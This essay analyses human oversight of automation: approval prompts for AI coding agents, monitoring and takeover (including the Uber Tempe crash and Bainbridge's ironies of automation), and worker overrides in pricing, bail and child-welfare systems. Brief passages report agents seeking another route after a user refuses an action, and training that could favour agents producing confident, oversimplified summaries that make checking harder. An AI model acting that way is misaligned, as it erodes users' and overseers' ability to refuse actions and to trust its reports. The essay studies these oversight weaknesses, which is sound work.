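Requiring approval could still be worthwhile for an action that nobody can undo, even if the approval step almost never stops anything. A company can restore a file that an agent overwrites if it has a backup, but it can't restore the customer database if the agent deletes the only copy. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly based their decisions on the consequences and on whether they could reverse them.

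The gain formula shows when such an approval saves more than it costs. Suppose the delivery company's engineers use a coding agent and their time costs $60 an hour. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each approval, which would cost $0.13 at that rate. If the engineers also refuse 3% of good requests, and each of those refusals costs $0.50, the total cost is about $0.15 per request. The table assumes that a bad action costs $50,000.

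| Arrangement | Share of bad actions the engineer stops | Approval pays if bad actions are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 13.6% | 1 in 46,000 |
| Engineer alone, after 50 prompts | 5% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Engineer in addition to the automated check | 0.6% | 1 in 1,900 |

Even an inattentive engineer is therefore worth having if there is no other protection and the possible loss is large. The case is much weaker once the company has an automated check, because the engineer stops few of the actions that the check misses. Few companies would let an agent run if one command in 1,900 caused a $50,000 loss. But the rate could easily be that high among the small number of commands that change live systems, and engineers who saw only those requests might also read them more carefully.

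Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the earlier article warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review there. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the default for new terminal sessions on all plans, but Claude Code won't automatically approve certain deletions of critical files, except under one setting that users can change. Blocking actions that should never happen is safer than asking for approval, because people can click through a request.

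An approver also has to be free to refuse. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that nobody will stop a process if they expect to be penalized for it. An engineer who is blamed for every delay but not for every accident will learn to approve. Refusing once may not be enough, since agents look for another way after a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, an agent that keeps pushing for something the user has already refused can seriously damage their trust.

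Approval can also serve as evidence of consent. The gain formula leaves this out because it counts only the errors that an approver corrects or causes. With the figures above, the record of a click would have to be worth about $0.15 to cover its cost. But if people click only to dismiss a prompt, the record is poor evidence of consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

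Asking for approval matters most when the user's instructions are ambiguous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, and would have a reason to read a question about that one action.

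## Watching the system and taking over

A monitor watches the process continuously and has nothing to decide for most of the shift, whereas an approver deals with one request at a time. At the delivery company, a dispatcher acting as monitor would watch couriers move across a map while the program assigns their orders, and would take control if the program started sending them to the wrong places.

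The dispatcher then has to notice the failure, work out what has gone wrong, and assign orders by hand until the program works again. Each of these steps can go wrong, because attention drifts during a long, uneventful watch, people lose track of a situation when they aren't acting in it, and skills decay without use.

Taking over also requires enough people. If the company makes its 10,000 daily assignments over ten hours and a dispatcher needs one minute for each, replacing the program takes 17 dispatchers. One person monitoring the system could run only a small district by hand.

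### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these weaknesses tend to appear together. When designers automate whatever they can in a chemical plant or a cockpit, the work left for the operator is often dealing with abnormal conditions. But people learn to do that well by controlling the process by hand every day, which the operator no longer does.

Operators take over when something is wrong, so controlling the process will probably require unusual actions. They need more skill and a lighter workload than average at that point, but they are out of practice and have a fault to diagnose.

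Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it makes them. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The person monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, a dispatcher can see that 40 couriers are waiting outside one shop, but not that the program keeps choosing the second-best courier.

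The argument applies best to systems that rarely fail. Operators who deal with alarms all day already get plenty of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for a company that bought the system to save on staff.

### Attention

Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies, such as those by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to detect rare faults. But alarms can fail too, and the operator is unlikely to notice, especially if the alarms have worked well for years.

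Making people do something while they watch doesn't necessarily help. Plant managers used to have operators write down instrument readings at regular intervals, but as Bainbridge pointed out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The findings for cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some also found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found it to be about the same as in manual driving.

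Half an hour is not a safe limit for monitoring. In the best-documented fatal crash of a self-driving car with a human monitor, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, and to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events.

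| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
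| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

The system tracked the woman until the impact, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, even though braking would have made the impact less severe. The design relied on the operator instead. An operator who waited for the system to recognise the danger would have had 1.2 seconds to take over, less than half the average takeover time in the driving studies.

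The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. A driver at 45 mph who took 2.7 seconds to react and then braked hard on the dry road would stop within about 85 metres. The car was roughly 100 metres from the woman when the system first detected her, though a driver might have seen her later than the sensors did.

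Uber had removed several protections that could have made up for an inattentive operator. While its system was driving, Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had fitted a tablet that made the monitoring simpler, but NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody to notice a lapse.

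A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking away for long periods throughout the trip. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether its operators were watching the road, but rarely did. Fortune also reports that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The operator was supposed to watch the road but had a television show on. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor supervision among the contributing factors. It also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works, so Uber should have expected some operators to behave like this. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's own safety systems available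 again. It also told NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, in which case the pedestrian's safety would not have depended on the operator.

### Awareness of the situation

A person who is watching attentively may still not understand the process well enough to take it over. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand keep in mind predictions about what it will do next and plans for how to respond. These take time to build, so manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who has to act at once has no time to prepare in this way.

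Automation can also hide a problem in its early stages by compensating for it. At the delivery company, the program might cover a shortage of couriers in one district by borrowing some from the next. Deliveries would look normal on the dispatcher's map until both districts ran out of couriers.

If losing touch in this way is a general problem, people should cope worse with a failure the more the system had been doing for them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues named this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder, and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when a system takes over more of the functions of gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting, or does more within one of them.

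A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. With more automation, performance improved in normal operation (+0.51) but got worse when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall (−0.29), though the results were inconsistent across experiments.

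Both performance effects were stronger in experiments where the more automated version also recommended or took an action, while the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. Wickens and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of what is going on. For the delivery company, this would favour a program that shows where couriers are running short and leaves dispatchers to decide whom to move. But only six of the 18 experiments made this comparison, and not all six tested a breakdown, so the finding supports trying such a design but doesn't prove that it works. Dispatchers also could not make 10,000 assignments a day this way.

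The ranks show which condition did better but not by how much. Most participants were students, who had learned the task shortly before the experiment. Professional operators know their process far better and might lose less when they stop controlling it.

### The nuclear simulator dispute

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, while a computer system carried out varying amounts of each procedure. The crews had to deal with a relief valve that stuck open. More automation did not make them significantly worse at this, and their awareness of the situation rose instead of falling.

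Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed, not the automation. A system that helps crews follow procedures might well help them with a stuck valve, but this doesn't show how they would manage if the system itself suggested a wrong step or stopped working.

They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. But someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The operators' self-ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch as automation increased. The study also had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance.

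In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They answered the objection about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. These results make a large effect unlikely in this setting, but they do not answer the objection about the valve.

Another study of nuclear procedures came closer to the original prediction. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but made them less aware of the situation.

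The two sides are partly discussing different jobs. Some monitors handle faults in the process while the automation keeps working, and for them the simulator study is reassuring. Others, like the operator in Tempe, are there to catch the automation's own mistakes. The simulator study provides little evidence about that job, and the laboratory experiments, though simple, are closer to it.

### Skills

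Bainbridge notes that experienced operators can move a plant to a new level of output with few adjustments, and the plant settles smoothly. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may lose manual skill and overcorrect too, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

A company may not notice the loss of skill for years, because the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually its former manual operators. Their successors never had those skills. If the delivery company introduced its program five years ago, its newer dispatchers may never have planned a courier's evening themselves, and they won't remember much of their classroom training under pressure if they haven't practised.

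In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported what may be a similar decline among doctors in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After the AI arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

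The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the comparison was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

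The doctors may also have lost a habit rather than a skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less carefully without the boxes, but might recover quickly once they realise this. A trial that gave AI to randomly chosen doctors and then tested everyone without it would separate the effect of the AI from changes in patients and workload. Further tests over the following weeks would show whether the doctors recovered.

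### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting results and solving problems themselves, and they need those skills to judge what the agent does. They also have to follow the agent's plans, actions and explanations, which it produces faster than they can read.

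The paper adds a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour agents that write confident, oversimplified summaries. Those summaries make careful checking even harder, so the next round of approvals is an even less reliable sign of good work.

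The paper argues that a search engine returns a page for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions in a plan already under way. This is its response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It also argues that better explanations would not solve the problem, because people need time and judgement to assess those too, and an explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more.

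These replies are reasonable, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show that supervising causes the loss. If people lose practice because they delegate, they would lose it even if they didn't supervise, and an employer could restore it by giving them back some of the work.

Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new users do, which partly contradicts the view that oversight simply wears people down. However, users may interrupt because they have changed their minds, and those who keep using the tool may have been more attentive from the start. Interruption counts also don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

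### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as evidence of how much people value their skills, but the operators were also getting practice that they weren't officially allowed.

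The delivery company can estimate what such practice would cost. Suppose its dispatchers make 100 assignments a day by hand, spending a minute on each and getting 5% wrong instead of 2%. That costs $40 in wages and $30 in extra errors each day, or about $25,600 a year. Suppose the program also fails for four hours once a year, 17 dispatchers are available to take over, and practice has cut their error rate during the failure from 20% to 10%. Over the 4,000 assignments they make in that time, this saves $4,000. The practice would pay for itself only if such failures happened more than six times a year, or if each error cost much more than $10. Each dispatcher would also make only about six practice assignments a day, which may be too few to keep up the skill.

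Where failures are rare and stopping does little harm, it makes more sense to shut the system down than to rely on a manual takeover. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown for processes that can stop easily and with little loss. A delivery company can stop accepting orders for an evening, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its pilots need practice at taking over.

In medicine, having doctors work without AI to stay in practice could harm some patients. If the Polish figures are taken at face value, doctors who did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in 29 fewer patients than if they had used it. The difference could be due to chance, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to tell patients that their doctor was working without AI to stay in practice.

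Staff can practise on a simulator without risking harm to real customers or patients. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but only a realistic one can train fast, accurate reactions. The delivery company could build a cheap simulator by replaying the orders from a busy Friday. An hour of practice a month for 17 dispatchers would cost about $4,900 a year in wages. That is much less than the cost of daily manual work, but more than the $4,000 worth spending if the system fails once a year.

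Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they also have to teach general ways of investigating a problem. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Jamieson and Skraaning did not compare the trained professional crews in the nuclear simulator with untrained people, so their study can't show how much training helps.

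Most drivers get no comparable training. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) draw on the experience of airline pilots to propose minimum training standards for people who drive partly automated cars. They note that pilots sometimes found it harder to pay attention when they worked with automation, and that the automation itself was often what distracted them. Training can warn drivers about this, but a warning cannot replace repeated practice in taking over.

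### Rotation and second watchers

Attention fades within about half an hour, so an obvious remedy is to change the person monitoring the system every half hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Working without AI also gives them practice at the task.

However, short watches conflict with the need to build up awareness. If a new monitor needs 15 minutes to get a feel for the process before taking responsibility, a 30-minute watch takes 45 minutes of paid time. At a wage of $24 an hour, each hour of cover then costs $36. Without those 15 minutes, the new monitor would be alert but would know little about what had been happening.

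Having two people watch on staggered shifts could reduce this conflict, because one of them would always know the recent history. But it doubles the wage bill, and each person may leave the work to the other. Uber's test cars had two operators until the company decided one was enough. The crash happened after that change, but a single crash can't show how much safer two operators were.

An employer also needs to know whether the people monitoring the system are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors and giving people a break or retraining when they miss them. Bainbridge warned against raising the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The delivery company could avoid losing dispatchers' trust by telling them that some alerts are tests and ensuring that no test affects a real order. Cameras can record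 where people look, as they can in cars. This is a more direct check, but it is also workplace surveillance, and managers may start using the recordings to judge staff for other purposes.

### Showing what the system is about to do

Someone monitoring a system has more time to prevent a mistake if they can see its next step. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives examples from aviation of cockpits that did not make clear to pilots what the automatic flight system was doing. It argues that designers should make a system's state and behaviour clear even when it is working as intended, because accidents happen then too. A dispatcher's map, for example, might show where the program plans to send couriers over the next ten minutes and mark any district it is borrowing them from.

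Such displays cost less than extra staff, but Bainbridge pointed out that operators won't keep looking at a screen if the computer almost never fails. A program that can calculate the correct values for the screen can also compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm. The display is then most useful after the alarm, when the dispatcher has to work out what is happening.

Making decisions easy to follow can also make them worse. For a person to check a computer's reasoning in detail, the computer must use methods the person understands and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if another method would give better results. Bainbridge suspected that operators might learn less about a process if the display was so clear that they never had to think about it. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays helped people cope with failures, but it included too few experiments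 to rule out a benefit.

A more ambitious idea is for the system to give work back to people when they have too little to do and take it away when they have too much. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed research on this approach, called adaptive automation, which some researchers see as a way to prevent both complacency and the loss of manual skills. But people need time to switch from watching to controlling, and they must always know which tasks are theirs. If the delivery program handed a district to a dispatcher who didn't notice, the couriers there would be left waiting for instructions while the dispatcher thought the program was still sending them.

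## Overriding the system with local knowledge

Workers can correct the system without taking over from it. At the delivery company, a packer who delays a collection by ten minutes and a courier who rides around a closed street are both overriding the system.

Overrides like these use information that the program lacks. Others correct a flaw in the program, such as routing loaded bicycles up a steep hill. But an override can also come from overconfidence, an old routine, a rule of thumb that ignores differences between cases, or a reaction to yesterday's events. Whether the good overrides outweigh the bad depends on the type of case and the person making them.

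### Two pricing experiments at Zalando

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers in Europe (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Each week, Zalando's program forecasts the demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. It then chooses the discounts that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits stop it from changing a price too sharply from one week to the next. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the program's discount with a larger one. During the study, they did this for about 7% of prices.

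These managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they give a product the same discount in every country, because an average category contains about 39,000 products and nobody has time to price each one by country, as the program does. Some managers also told the researchers that they distrusted the program because they couldn't see how it worked.

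Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides before testing them. For each one, they used the company's forecasts to predict how the product's profit margin would differ between the manager's price and the program's.

The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and included only overrides from the worse half of this ranking, to limit the risk to the business. For 15 days, Zalando ignored the managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of similar products and applied them to the others. The managers didn't know about the experiment.

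The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the chosen groups. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to reprice.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half of the ranking | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13%, could be chance |
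| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −21% | +11%, could be chance |
| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is less impressive than it looks because Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides in place. Going from a €100 loss to a €137 profit would count as 237%, and part of this sample was making a loss.

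The second experiment also included overrides from the worse half, but blocking them raised profit by only about 11%, with a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. The researchers attribute the lack of a significant result to the smaller sample, but the estimate is also far lower than in the first experiment. The countries and dates differed, which may explain some of the gap. It is therefore uncertain how much harm the worse overrides do. The benefit of the better ones is clearer, since profit fell by about a third without them.

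Blocking all overrides changed revenue and profit by less than 4% across Zalando's whole range, including the many products no manager had touched, and that difference could be due to chance. Good and bad overrides partly cancelled each other out, so a company that looked only at this total could wrongly conclude that overrides don't matter.

Both experiments were short. Managers often discount a product because they think Zalando has too much of it, and blocking the discounts in the first experiment cut sales by 65%. Zalando may have had to sell the leftover clothes more cheaply later. Two weeks of profit figures wouldn't include that loss, so they may make blocking look better than it was.

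The overrides probably did harm partly by making prices more uniform across countries. When Zalando blocked them, prices varied more between countries, as the program intended. Huelden and colleagues suggest that in the good overrides, managers were right to go beyond the limits that stop the program from making drastic changes. Zalando set those limits because its forecasts can be wrong, and a large discount is safer when a manager and the forecast both support it.

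The ranking relies on the company's own forecasts, so it may score a good override poorly when the manager knows about a trend that the forecast misses. It still separated better overrides from worse ones on average, perhaps because many of the bad ones were mistakes that the forecast could detect, such as a deep discount in a country where the product was already selling well.

### New products and old habits

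In an experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for a new part, while a merchant might know which cars were about to need it. For a part that had sold steadily for ten years, the history probably contained most of what the merchant knew. If so, the retailer could have kept the useful overrides by allowing them only for growing products, without evaluating individual merchants.

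The size of an override may also help predict whether it will improve the result. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 study of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments by staff tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. Perhaps people make small changes because they want to contribute, and large ones when they know something definite. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites another study in which only small deviations helped, so a company would have to check which pattern applies to its own staff.

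Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where a program recommended markdowns and country managers made the decisions. The program had raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it after the full launch in 2010. Before the program existed, they had set prices by looking at how quickly the stock would run out, and they kept doing so even though their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to clear the stock made managers 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation, and each extra price they had to set made them 6.8% more likely. Franchise managers tended, if anything, to follow the program more when they were busy.

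Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the program was maximising, which made no significant difference. When it added a reference point so that managers could tell a good figure from a bad one, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Some poor overrides therefore come from a poor display, and a company can reduce them without taking away managers' authority.

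### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Pricing experiments show which kinds of override work but provide little evidence about who overrides well. Bail decisions provide better evidence, although a judge can take much longer to decide than a dispatcher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020.

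An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people or fewer. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores.

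Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though that figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. About 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because its standard error of 6 points allows anything from almost none to just over a fifth. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on this group suggestive because of the small number of judges.

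The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or came from another state, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

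Worse judges also reacted more to vivid events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The case gave almost no information about the next defendants, but the worse judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A dispatcher who has just taken a call from a furious customer may be similarly inclined to change the next few routes for no good reason.

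A company can't easily identify good overriders from their background. Judges' experience, sex, race, politics and legal training did not predict their performance. Only previous police work did, and former officers were less likely to be among the better judges. How often judges overrode the recommendations also did not predict how well they performed, although in an earlier study of hiring that Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who overrode recommendations most often ended up with worse employees.

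### A fault in child-welfare screening

The bail algorithm was working normally, but overrides should be more useful when a system has gone wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how staff on a child-welfare hotline there decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate.

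From August 2016, staff saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For some time, the software wrongly read certain facts about families as zero, which made some of the displayed scores too high or too low, though most of the errors were small.

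Staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the families in the underestimated cases they investigated later received services, compared with 15% for the others in that range.

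The staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the software. They could still open the original records, which contained the correct facts. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so their judgement didn't depend on the part that had failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always had the score, might not do as well.

These results are encouraging, but staff still went along with more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels. They also closed about a third of all labelled reports, so they weren't correcting just the wrong ones. Even a corrected score is only a better prediction, so a decision that departs from it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial of an algorithm in child protection, likewise concludes that such a tool can improve decisions even if workers don't follow it automatically.

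For the delivery company, this suggests that dispatchers should be able to see the orders and street reports themselves, not just the program's summary of them. If the program starts reading every order's weight as zero, a dispatcher who sees only its proposed vehicle has no way to notice.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Most of these systems are several years old, and better models leave less for people to correct. This can happen quickly, as it has in hurricane forecasting. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare many computer models, add their own judgement and issue an official forecast. In June 2025 the center began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind.

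The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the center's finding that in 2025 DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by 6 September 2026 the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

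The center's track forecasts would have been more accurate if it had published the model's forecast unchanged. But the specialists also want a forecast that doesn't jump about, because officials use it to decide whether to evacuate a coast. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, the model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecast moved back and forth while the official one shifted gradually eastwards. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

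A fair test of an override therefore has to measure the outcome the override was meant to improve. For example, a dispatcher might leave a courier on a slightly slower route to avoid confusing them with a third change of plan in ten minutes. A company that measures only travel time will record this as a mistake.

Human forecasters' steadiness may also be becoming less valuable. Dan Brown, head of operations at the National Hurricane Center, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. But for Hurricane Isaias in October, the center's director, Michael Brennan, found the AI models more consistent than the older physics-based ones. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane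 Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters kept close to DeepMind's model from the first advisory. As forecasters rely more on the model, comparing it with the official forecast will show less about what people add.

Also, unlike in Zalando's experiment, nobody randomly withheld the specialists' changes. A season contains few storms, too. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count only 13 tropical storms and 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic in 2025. The center issues many forecasts for each storm, but if a model's forecast for a storm is wrong on Monday, it may well be wrong again on Tuesday. The model's lead is convincing mainly because it has lasted for two seasons and covers several ocean regions.

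### Deciding which overrides to allow

In the pricing and bail studies, allowing every override would have let through many harmful ones, while allowing none would have blocked some good ones. Companies should therefore grant override rights by type of case and by person, based on measured results. If the overrides they allow are good enough, people and the system together will perform better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

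Suppose the hypothetical delivery company measures the gains from overrides, net of the time people spend on them, by randomly holding some back and comparing the results.

| Override | Number a day | Average gain | Daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer delays a collection | 80 | +$6 | +$480 |
| Courier changes the order of stops | 60 | +$3 | +$180 |
| Dispatcher moves an order because of traffic | 50 | −$2 | −$100 |
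| Dispatcher moves an order after an angry call | 60 | −$6 | −$360 |

Overrides gain the company a total of $200 a day, so it would lose money by banning them all. If it allowed only the two types that help, it would gain $660 a day.

It could also compare individual dispatchers. Suppose ten dispatchers each move five orders a day because of traffic. Two of them gain $4 each time, perhaps because they used to be couriers, and the other eight lose $3.50. Letting only those two make such changes would gain another $40 a day. With these figures, most of the benefit comes from sorting changes by type of case, and sorting them by person adds a little. Sorting by person could matter more in a job like that of the bail judges, who handle similar cases with very different skill.

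A company could instead limit the number of overrides and let people choose when to use them. In the model in *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026), a person should use an override only if it would gain more than they could expect from saving it. Suppose a dispatcher has one override left and two orders still to come. Half of all orders offer no gain from an override, and the rest offer $10 on average. Saving the override for the second order is therefore worth $5 on average, so the dispatcher should use it on the first only if it would gain more than $5.

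Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, making every gain ten times larger does not change how often people should override the system. That frequency depends instead on the shape of the distribution. If a few cases offer enormous gains, people should wait for them, and if most gains are similar, they should use their overrides sooner.

An override budget discourages trivial changes, but it assumes that people can tell how much an override will gain. Most of the bail judges apparently couldn't tell. A budget would also force a packer to ration reports of late orders, even though nearly all of those reports help. It suits skilled people who share a scarce resource, such as spare couriers, better than it suits packers.

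### Small samples

One person's results are hard to measure. Suppose the gain from a single traffic override varies with a standard deviation of $15, because many things besides the override affect a delivery. The company holds back half of the overrides at random. After 20 working days, it has 100 overrides per dispatcher, and its estimate of each dispatcher's average gain has a standard error of:

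> $15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = $3

A dispatcher who really loses $3.50 per override would then appear to gain money about one time in eight. With eight such dispatchers, on average one would look skilled by luck. To reduce the standard error to $1, the company would need about 900 overrides from each dispatcher, or 180 working days of data.

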